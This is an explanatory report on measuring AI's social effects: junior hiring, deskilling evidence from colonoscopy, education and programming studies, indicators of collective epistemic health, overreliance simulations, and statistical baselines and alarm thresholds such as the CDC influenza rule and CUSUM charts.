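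Administrative records from the Census Bureau cover far more workers. Using these records, Tucker, a researcher at the Bureau, found that early-career hiring fell in industries highly exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, although Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of these trends may have started earlier. The records identify workers by age and industry but not by occupation, so a bank's young programmers and young security guards are counted together.

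Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data source would frequently record every job in the economy, along with each worker's age and occupation. Employers already report wages to state governments for unemployment insurance. Adding job titles to those reports would supply much of the missing data, but firms would have to do extra work and use the same titles for the same jobs.

### Which indicators to watch

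Economists, civil servants and campaigners ranked possible indicators at a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, which the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute organised. According to Social Europe, they gave the highest priority to four:

- *Vacancies for junior jobs.* These could reveal a fall in hiring before it affects employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling, so adverts could hold steady while hiring falls. Counting new hires would be slower but safer.
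- *AI exposure and adoption by occupation.* This shows where to look, but not whether anyone is worse off. Participants complained that people often treat a job's estimated exposure as its risk of disappearing.
- *Changes in firm structure caused by AI.* A falling ratio of junior to senior staff would be a clear example. The ratio is easy to calculate from payroll records. Showing that AI caused the change is as difficult as it is for layoffs.
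- *Labour's share of GDP.* This measures what workers as a group might lose. It also moves with energy prices, profits and housing costs, and it is too broad to show that a small group is in trouble.

Europe could not yet produce all four quickly. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, publishes dashboards on employment and online vacancies, but some still relied on 2024 data. Cedefop also forecasts automation using occupational exposure scores, without checking them against later changes in employment.

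Workshop participants also warned that jobs can get worse before they disappear. An employer might monitor staff more closely or expect them to work faster while pay and headcount stay the same. None of the trackers described here would detect these changes. An annual survey of the same workers about their pace of work and how closely software monitors them could detect them, particularly if it started before their employer introduced AI.

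## Measuring skills with the AI switched off

Payroll records and benefit claims show who has work, but not what those people could still do without AI. As with the clerks at the two insurance offices, the quality of their work doesn't show this either while the AI is running, and it can even improve as their skill declines. Suppose a reviewer and an AI tool check the same documents independently. The reviewer finds 80% of the errors and the tool finds 90%, so together they miss 2%. Over the next two years, the reviewer's own rate falls to 40%, while a new version of the tool finds 97%. Together they now miss 1.8%, so the documents are slightly better, and only a test with the tool off would show the reviewer's decline.

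### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

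*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Once the tool was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The comparison left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. Working without AI, the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

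However, the workload rose at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

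The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result. Adjusting for the reason for the colonoscopy was harder because it was unknown for 37% of patients.

The results with the tool switched on also suggest that something other than lost skill was involved. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their rate without AI in the first period, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 points. With a benefit that large and no other change, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. Either the doctors had become less careful even when the tool was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the tool helped much less than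 in trials.

If the doctors did get worse, it isn't clear that they had forgotten anything. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A formal test could miss that decline, because people concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them.

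### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma:

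| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase and should have been improving. A loss of skill could have cancelled out what they had learned and left their adjusted rate steady.

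The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that planned to stop using its tool, but much less so for one whose tool failed without warning.

A hospital in Japan provides a closer comparison, because its doctors kept using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years in which half of the examination rooms had the AI tool and the same doctors worked in both kinds of room. Their detection without AI did not decline. However, the study covers only one centre, and the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years.

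Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study had found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the tool might distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so differences between the patients were a more likely cause. But Henry and East's general warning applies to any skill test. If AI can raise a detection rate by finding tiny adenomas, that rate may stop predicting who gets cancer, so a monitoring programme should also record how serious the findings are. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

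### Skills that people never acquire

Most of these doctors learned to find adenomas before they had AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies. Someone who works with AI from the first day has no unaided skill to lose, but may never develop it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Pupils with AI did better during practice. The summary *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that when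 the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. GPT Tutor's design largely prevented this loss. A school that recorded only whether pupils used AI would not have distinguished the GPT Base group from the GPT Tutor group.

Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

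How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four participants who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two others who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) notes that, apart from their follow-up questions, these two worked in nearly the same way as the four who delegated. The groups were small and participants chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect who was keenest to learn. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a year later.

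However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later achieved better quality scores than those who learned without it, though the study included only six doctors. Still, a tool that points out an adenoma on the image a trainee is viewing may teach them something, while a tool that supplies finished code may not.

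Losing a skill and never acquiring it require different measurements. To detect loss, analysts should test the same people repeatedly. To detect a failure to learn, they should compare people at the same career stage in different years, such as nurses two years after qualifying in 2022 and in 2028. Suppose newcomers replace 40 of a department's 100 veteran nurses. If veterans keep scoring 90 and newcomers level off at 70, the average drops from 90 to 82, although no individual has become worse. Refresher courses for veterans would not fix this decline. If firms also hire fewer beginners, each year's result will be less certain because there will be fewer newcomers to test.

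### Designing a sentinel programme

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They also recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. A sentinel programme could combine both practices across many workplaces.

The programme should start with work in which people must take over if the AI fails and experts can agree on the right answer. Colonoscopy, emergency triage and code review qualify. Advertising doesn't, because judges disagree about what good copy is and nobody comes to harm if a copywriter works slowly for a day. The sites should include heavy users of AI, light users and a few that have not adopted it. As many as possible should begin testing before AI arrives. The programme also needs scores from people who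 trained without AI, because such people will become harder to find every year.

The drawback of frequent testing is that it also gives staff practice at working unassisted. A hospital that switches off its AI tool every Friday may preserve the skill it is trying to monitor. That is good for its patients, but it makes the hospital a poor guide to others that never switch off. One solution is to randomly assign some staff to monthly sessions without the tool and others to a single session a year. If only the second group declines, that would show that the skill fades without regular practice and that monthly sessions can prevent the loss.

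Comparing results over time requires tasks of equal difficulty. In formal tests, organisers can reuse a secret set of cases in every round and replace the rest. In real work, the difficulty depends on which cases come in. Among the Polish patients, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of those aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients dropped from 55% to 45%, the detection rate would fall by about two percentage points even if the doctors' skill stayed the same. Choosing unassisted days at random and reporting results separately by age and reason for examination would remove much of this problem.

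Switching off a useful tool can also harm people. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, as in the trials, then leaving it off for 820 patients means doctors will find adenomas in about 66 fewer people. A safer method is to let the doctor inspect each section of the bowel and record the findings, then turn the AI on for a second look before moving on. This makes the examination longer, and doctors may be less careful if they know the AI will check after them. In a mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Testing doctors on recorded videos carries no risk to patients, but it shows only whether doctors recognise an adenoma, not whether they steer the camera to it. Programmers are easier to test safely because they can look for planted faults in a copy of the program that no customer uses.

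### How many tests are enough

The number of procedures depends on how small a decline the programme needs to detect. For a comparison of two rates, *p₁* before and *p₂* after, the usual formula for the number in each period is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%:

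*n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 820*

Detecting a fall half as large, to 25.4%, would require about 3,400 procedures in each period. Both figures hold only if the procedures are independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be alike. If a programme sampled a different set of 20 doctors in each period, with 41 procedures each, a correlation of only 0.02 between results from the same doctor would raise the requirement from 820 to nearly 1,500. Following the same doctors through both periods avoids much of this increase, because stable differences between them cancel out.

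The formula gives the Polish study about a 75% chance of detecting a six-point fall, if we ignore the similarity between results from the same doctor. The Norwegian trial had nearly a 90% chance among its experienced doctors but only about 60% among the others, so its finding of no deskilling is considerably weaker for the second group.

Few hospitals could reach these numbers alone. If each switched off AI for one colonoscopy in ten, a programme would need 8,200 colonoscopies a quarter to obtain 820 unassisted ones. That would take about 20 hospitals doing 400 each. Tests that give every person a score need much smaller samples. Detecting a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found would take about 29 people in each group.

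### School and adult skill surveys

Governments already run large tests that people take without AI. The OECD's PISA assesses 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years, and its Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem-solving about once a decade. Both use representative samples, so they include people who learned with AI, people who never used it and people whose teachers used AI.

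Test scores were falling in some countries before generative AI could have had much effect. Average mathematics scores across OECD countries dropped by about 15 points between the 2018 and 2022 rounds of PISA, and most pupils sat the later test months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. School closures during the pandemic are one likely cause, but in several countries, including Finland, scores had started falling long before the pandemic. Among adults, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark between the surveys of the early 2010s and those of 2022–23. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence that AI is eroding skills, unless it was steeper than the earlier trend or steeper among pupils who delegated more of their schoolwork to AI.

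These surveys are also slow. The OECD published the 2022 PISA results in December 2023, and a country that relied on the adult survey might wait ten years to learn that a skill had disappeared. The surveys also don't test occupational skills, such as a nurse's ability to triage patients. They are most useful for checking the general abilities that those skills depend on, like reading a long document carefully.

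### Which skills can people safely lose?

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Most people can no longer do long division quickly, and few would call that a public health problem. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar point about colonoscopy. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less, but they can put their attention elsewhere, such as inspecting the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth, and the overall result may be better. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed colorectal cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other things also changed between the two periods, but if AI caused even part of that improvement, a drop of a few percentage points in unaided detection might be acceptable.

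Van de Sande and colleagues add, however, that the shift becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. How much an absent tool matters depends largely on whether the work can wait. A clinic can usually rebook a routine colonoscopy for the following week, but an emergency department can't postpone triage until its software is working. The ability to triage patients without AI is therefore worth protecting even if outages are rare.

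A misleading tool is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to take over. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically may miss growths that the AI doesn't recognise. Nobody would know to rebook these patients, because the examination appears to have gone well. A clinic that decides to let unaided detection decline would need another way to find the AI's misses. For example, a second doctor could review a random sample of recordings without seeing the marks, but that doctor would still need to be good at unaided detection.

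## Measuring the health of shared knowledge

Skill tests measure individuals, but people also rely on knowledge they can't check themselves. A doctor who prescribes a new drug relies on the people who ran the trials, reviewed the results and corrected the mistakes. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the think tank Demos, uses the term "epistemic security" for a society's collective ability to produce and use reliable information. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could weaken such abilities: AI can persuade and manipulate people, people can hand over their thinking to it, and feedback loops can narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems both draw on. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, so an indicator must be able to show improvement as well as harm.

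No agreed measure exists. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call quantifying collective epistemic health an open problem. They add that lost thinking skills may take years to show, while AI changes so fast that a long study may no longer apply when it ends. It is easier to measure the parts separately:

| Part | Healthy result | Possible measure |
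|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | People get settled questions right | A repeated quiz of a representative sample |
| Checking of sources | People check important claims before relying on them | How often people open sources or notice planted errors |
| Diversity of ideas | People working on the same problem explore different answers | Average similarity between their texts |
| Human contribution | People add to and correct the sources that others use | Public answers to new problems; time taken to correct errors |
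| Trust that matches reliability | People rely on AI where it is reliable and check it elsewhere | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |

Some of these parts can improve while others get worse. If everyone in a town asked the same accurate assistant, their beliefs might become more accurate, but they might also check claims less often and write less for others to use.

### Accuracy of beliefs

National surveys in the United States have asked adults much the same few science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, since the early 1990s. The average score has been roughly six in ten correct, with little change over two decades. This gives the quiz a long baseline from before generative AI. The quiz also does well on most of the other adoption tests, because it counts people, it measures something other than AI use, and its scores would not fall if heavy AI use were harmless.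 Comparing heavy and light users would require adding questions about AI use to the same survey.

The quiz's weakness is that it asks about textbook facts, the subject on which AI is least likely to mislead anyone. A better version would also ask about things people have recently had to look up, such as what a new tax rule requires, and how sure they are of each answer. Two groups could both score 70%, but a group that is certain of its wrong answers is less likely to check them. Some of the interviews should take place in person, since people who answer online can ask a chatbot. The study of Claude conversations could identify conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, but it could seldom determine what the users came to believe. Repeating the quiz with the same people would help fill that gap.

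### Whether people open the sources

In 2025, the Pew Research Center published browsing data from 900 US adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, because Google shows them more often for questions than for searches where the person wants to reach a website, such as a bank's name.

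People report much more checking than this. In a 2025 survey in six countries by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, about a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. If that third clicked through on only half of their visits, the overall rate would be at least 17%. The two samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that indicators should use browsing records where possible.

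Click rates do poorly on the first adoption test, though they are not adoption measures. If AI summaries were always right, people would have little reason to open the sources, and the rate would fall without harm. People also don't need to check low-stakes answers, such as a library's closing time. Researchers could limit the count to answers with serious consequences, such as the dose of a medicine. They could also give volunteers a search assistant that occasionally misreports its source, as in the planted-error tests of code reviewers, and record how often they notice. The denominator would then be wrong answers, which are the ones people need to check.

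### Diversity of ideas

AI can improve each person's work while making a group's work more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which plot ideas from AI made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar to each other. A common way to measure this similarity is to have a program turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare every pair of lists and average the results.

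The broadest evidence is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity with AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result with AI would be more uniform than a randomly chosen result without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a larger loss of 0.863 standard deviations, but it used only six effect sizes for that estimate.

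The loss of variety was greater when the task limited what a sensible answer could be about than in open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a brick. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the effect also appeared in real-world quasi-experiments. It may continue after people stop using AI, according to de Rooij and Biskjaer. If so, comparing the same people's work with and without AI would underestimate the loss, because their unassisted work would have become more alike too. A better comparison would use work from before AI arrived.

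*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a study of 372,793 essays from four US universities, argues that AI can make the wording more varied while the underlying ideas converge. An indicator that counted only different words could therefore show an improvement while the range of ideas shrank.

Measures of meaning pass the first adoption test, because heavy use doesn't have to reduce diversity. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* found that giving people AI assistants with different personas can reduce the loss of diversity. However, less diversity isn't always harmful. Instructions for using an inhaler, for example, should be much the same everywhere.

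*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to find out when convergence harms scientific research. Each research team has a strategy of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular method to screen drugs. Teams can change one choice at a time, copy a successful neighbour or ask AI, which can advise on only some of the choices. When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the choices it advised on were largely separate from the rest and teams relied on it moderately. Otherwise, the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run.

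This happened because the value of one choice can depend on the others. A screening method might be the best on average but wrong for a drug that patients must take at home unsupervised. AI that tailored its advice to each team's situation helped under a wider range of conditions. A fall in diversity is therefore more worrying in fields where the parts of a problem depend heavily on one another.

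### Contributions to shared sources

Programmers have long posted questions on Stack Overflow, where anyone can read the answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The quality of posts, measured by readers' votes, did not change significantly, which suggests that the decline was not limited to trivial questions.

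The comparison sites help separate ChatGPT's effect from earlier trends, but they can't show that the drop did any harm. Programmers may have received good answers in private. The drop could still hurt the next person who has the same problem and finds no public answer, and AI developers who need human-written answers to train future models. A more direct indicator would start with a list of new problems, such as faults in recently released software, and record what share had a correct public answer within three months.

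Wikipedia's visitor count has a similar weakness. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, saw an unusual rise in apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil. Better detection showed that much of this traffic came from bots that imitated people. After correcting for this, the foundation reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of the previous year.

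Fewer visits may mean only that people read Wikipedia's information through a chatbot. The Wikimedia Foundation worries that fewer visitors will lead to fewer volunteers and donors. The number of regular editors would measure a loss of volunteers more directly than page views do, and the time that false statements stay on a page would show whether that loss affects readers. Wikipedia's edit history records when editors add and remove each statement. It doesn't identify errors that nobody has found, so researchers would also need to check a random sample of articles.

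Counting AI-written text is easier but less informative. Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and compared word frequencies in 2024 with those predicted from earlier years, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths. From the surplus of words that AI favours, such as "delves", they estimated that researchers had used AI on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. The estimate is careful and has a good baseline, but it measures only adoption. A researcher who used AI to correct the grammar of a sound abstract counts the same as one who let it invent a result. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate with the same limitation, that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

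Word counts will also become less reliable as authors learn to delete the telltale words. Journals could measure harm more directly by checking what share of the references in new papers lead to a real publication that supports the claim it is cited for.

### Calibration debt

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how much reliance independent evidence supports. Suppose a firm's staff accept 80% of an AI tool's answers without checking, while outside testing supports doing so for only 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points. Two years later, the firm has a better tool, and testing supports accepting 75% of its answers unchecked, but staff accept 95%. They now check 5% of answers instead of 20%, yet the gap has narrowed to 20 points. Someone tracking only the rate of checking would have concluded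 that the problem was getting worse.

A firm-wide average can also hide the gap. Staff who carefully check simple answers and accept difficult ones unread may check the right number overall but skip the ones that most need checking. Analysts should therefore calculate the gap separately for each kind of question, or record how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Both measures pass the first adoption test, because harmless heavy use would produce little or no gap. Their main drawback is that they require an independent test, which someone has to repeat whenever the tool changes.

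Experience may not close the gap between how much people rely on a tool and how reliable it is, because repeated satisfactory use can raise reliance and severe failures may be too rare to lower it again. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and an employee uses the tool 200 times a year, the employee has an 82% chance of not receiving such an answer that year. Across 5,000 employees, the tool would still give about 1,000 dangerously wrong answers a year. This mechanism is plausible, but the chart in *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* that shows the gap widening is an illustration and contains no data.

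### How a population can stop checking

People also learn how much to trust AI by watching one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly face a task and can do it alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, choose with some randomness, and then update their opinion of the AI. They learn the most when they verify an answer. When they accept one unchecked, they learn less and overestimate how good it was.

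When people only shared their experiences, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but average overreliance stayed at about 0.30. This measure counts a wrong answer that someone accepted unchecked as 1, a partly correct one as one half, and everything else as zero. The result changed when Biswas added *social proof*, which makes unchecked use more attractive as more of a person's contacts do it:

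*attraction of accepting = expected quality − cost + s × share of contacts who accepted unchecked last time*

When Biswas raised the strength of the social pull, *s*, from 0 to 0.6, with hard tasks and a poor AI, the share of tasks on which people verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although neither the AI nor the people had become less capable.

Small changes in attraction have large effects because they multiply the odds. With the simulation's settings, if *s* is 0.1 and all of a person's contacts accept answers unchecked, the person's odds of accepting an answer instead of verifying it become about 2.7 times as high. Each person who stops verifying then raises those odds for everyone else.

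People might not notice that they are verifying fewer AI answers. If employees each received 20 answers a week, and the share they verified fell steadily from 29% to almost nothing over three years, a typical employee would start by checking about six a week and would check one fewer every six months. Chance alone would move the weekly number up or down by about two, so the employee would struggle to see the trend. In a company with 1,000 such employees, chance would move the overall weekly rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, so anyone who tracked it would see the fall clearly within a few months.

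In a simplified mathematical version of the model, verification can collapse suddenly if social proof is strong enough, but in the full simulation, where people differ from one another, the decline was smooth. Biswas expects real overreliance to build up gradually too, which would make it harder to notice. An indicator designed to catch a sudden drop could therefore miss a gradual decline.

A better AI might not solve the problem. In a version of the simulation without social contact, people with a good AI and hard tasks relied on the AI in 98.5% of the cases where it would do better, but relied on their own judgment in only 4.5% of the cases where they would do better.

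Biswas also tested remedies with *s* at 0.3. "Regret" here is the average benefit that people lose by not making the best available choice:

| Condition | Verification | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| People see others accepting unchecked | 4% | 0.22 |
| Same, with cheaper checking | 12% | 0.24 |
| Same, with weaker social proof | 17% | 0.20 |
| Same, but people also see others verifying | 100% | 0.07 |

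Making checking easier did little because the social influence remained. The last result depends on a very strong response to seeing others verify, and a weaker response produced only a partial recovery.

None of these numbers is a forecast, because Biswas did not fit the model to data from real workplaces. The simulation shows that copying can be enough to make checking collapse, and it suggests which remedies to try first. It can't show how strong social proof is in real workplaces, how long a decline would take or what level of checking should raise an alarm. It also assumes that the AI never improves and that people's contacts never change. A company could test the main claim by showing some randomly chosen teams how often their colleagues verify answers, then comparing how often those teams and the others verify.

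### What a single score hides

Governments may prefer a single number to five separate ones. Labarre (2025), in *Epistemic Vulnerability*, built a single index for 20 Western democracies from surveys of 36,775 people. It combines how often people think they encounter false information, how much they distrust professional news media, and how many feel unable to tell true from false. *Data Sources*, a set of notes on the index, explains that to put the three components on the same scale, analysts subtract the average for all countries from each country's value and divide by the standard deviation. They then add the three results. Denmark scored −4.72, the United States 2.47 and Hungary, the most vulnerable, 3.92.

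A total can hide opposite scores on its components. A country that scores +1.5 on exposure to falsehoods, −1.5 on distrust and 0 on confusion gets the same total as a country that is average on all three. In the first country, people think they see many falsehoods but trust the news, so a government might want to look at social media before newspapers. Publishing the three components alongside the total would make this difference visible.

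The scaling can also hide changes over time. Each score is relative to the other countries, so the scores always add up to zero. If AI made an extra 10% of people in every country feel unable to tell true from false, and analysts recalculated the index in the usual way, no country's score would change. To detect such a change, they would need to keep the average and standard deviation from the first round and measure every later round against them.

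The index measures something other than AI use, and its surveys predate ChatGPT, so it could supply a baseline. But it is a single snapshot, which can't show whether scores were already rising. Scores were also higher where populist parties were stronger and lower where more people watched public television, so a later rise could result from an election or a cut to a broadcaster's budget. More fundamentally, all three components record what people feel, so a population that confidently believed false things would look healthy.

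### Who decides what counts as healthy

Labarre's index also counts distrust of the news media as a sign of poor health. In a country where the government controls much of the press, that distrust may be justified. The general objection is that whoever defines epistemic health can classify dissent as unhealthy, then use a bad score to justify suppressing it. The risk is greater when institutions are already in dispute. *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research* (2025) describes how accusations against the media, science and the courts have put these institutions under severe strain. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that society has no single set of goals for its shared knowledge. They also note concerns that AI designed to reflect a population's combined preferences could silence minority views.

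A monitoring programme can avoid much of this by tracking how people check claims and how accurate they are on settled questions, rather than their opinions. Someone who suspects a vaccine is dangerous and reads the trial report counts as having checked, whatever they conclude. To measure accuracy, the programme could ask questions that people on opposite sides would agree to settle the same way, such as what a published court ruling says or what last year's official budget was. It should fix the questions and answers in advance and let critics help choose them.

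This reply works, but experts have sometimes been wrong about questions they considered settled, so the programme has to be able to withdraw a question without counting everyone who gave the new answer as misinformed. Analysts would also learn little from the programme about contested subjects such as immigration or abortion, where AI's influence could matter a great deal. On those subjects, they could still track whether people's arguments were becoming more alike, without judging which arguments were right.

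## Setting baselines and alarm thresholds

If a company's reviewers miss 20% of planted errors one month and 24% the next, they may have become less careful, or the increase may be due to chance. To judge which is more likely, analysts need to know how much the miss rate normally varies. They estimate a baseline from a period when they believe the harm was absent, then set an alarm threshold far enough from it that ordinary variation seldom crosses the threshold.

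### The influenza rule

CDC estimates the normal level of influenza-like illness from "non-influenza weeks". These come in runs of at least two weeks, each with less than 2% of the season's positive influenza tests from public health laboratories. Using the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness in such weeks over the latest three seasons, CDC calculates:

*threshold = mean + 2 × standard deviation*

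For instance, a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points would give 3.1%, the national figure for 2025–26. CDC calls this a baseline, but it works as an alarm threshold. If the quiet weeks follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them, or one in 44, will exceed it by chance.

CDC calculates a separate threshold for each of ten regions and warns against applying the national threshold to them. The regional thresholds range from 2.0% in the region that includes Iowa and Kansas to 4.5% in the one that includes New York and New Jersey, so a reading of 3.5% would exceed the threshold in Iowa but not in New York. AI indicators may need separate thresholds for each industry for the same reason.

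### Adding up small changes

A rule that judges each reading separately is poor at detecting slow harm, which may produce a long run of readings that are all slightly high. A cumulative-sum chart adds these small excesses together. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes it as a tool mainly for detecting gradual shifts. For an indicator that rises as harm grows, analysts first convert each reading, *x*, into standard deviations from the baseline mean, then update a running total, *S*, which starts at zero:

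*z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation*

*new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)*

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. Subtracting *k* each time keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The statistical software JMP sets *k* by default to half the shift that the analyst wants to detect. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a good year doesn't hide a later decline.

In this invented example, reviewers normally miss 20% of planted errors, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The chart uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5:

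| Month | Errors missed | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 24% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 26% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 27% | 1.75 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 27% | 1.75 | 5.75 (alarm) |

No single month reached 28%, the threshold under the influenza rule, but the chart raised an alarm in the tenth month. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart with these settings that tracks both rises and falls averages 465 periods between false alarms, or nearly 39 years of monthly readings.

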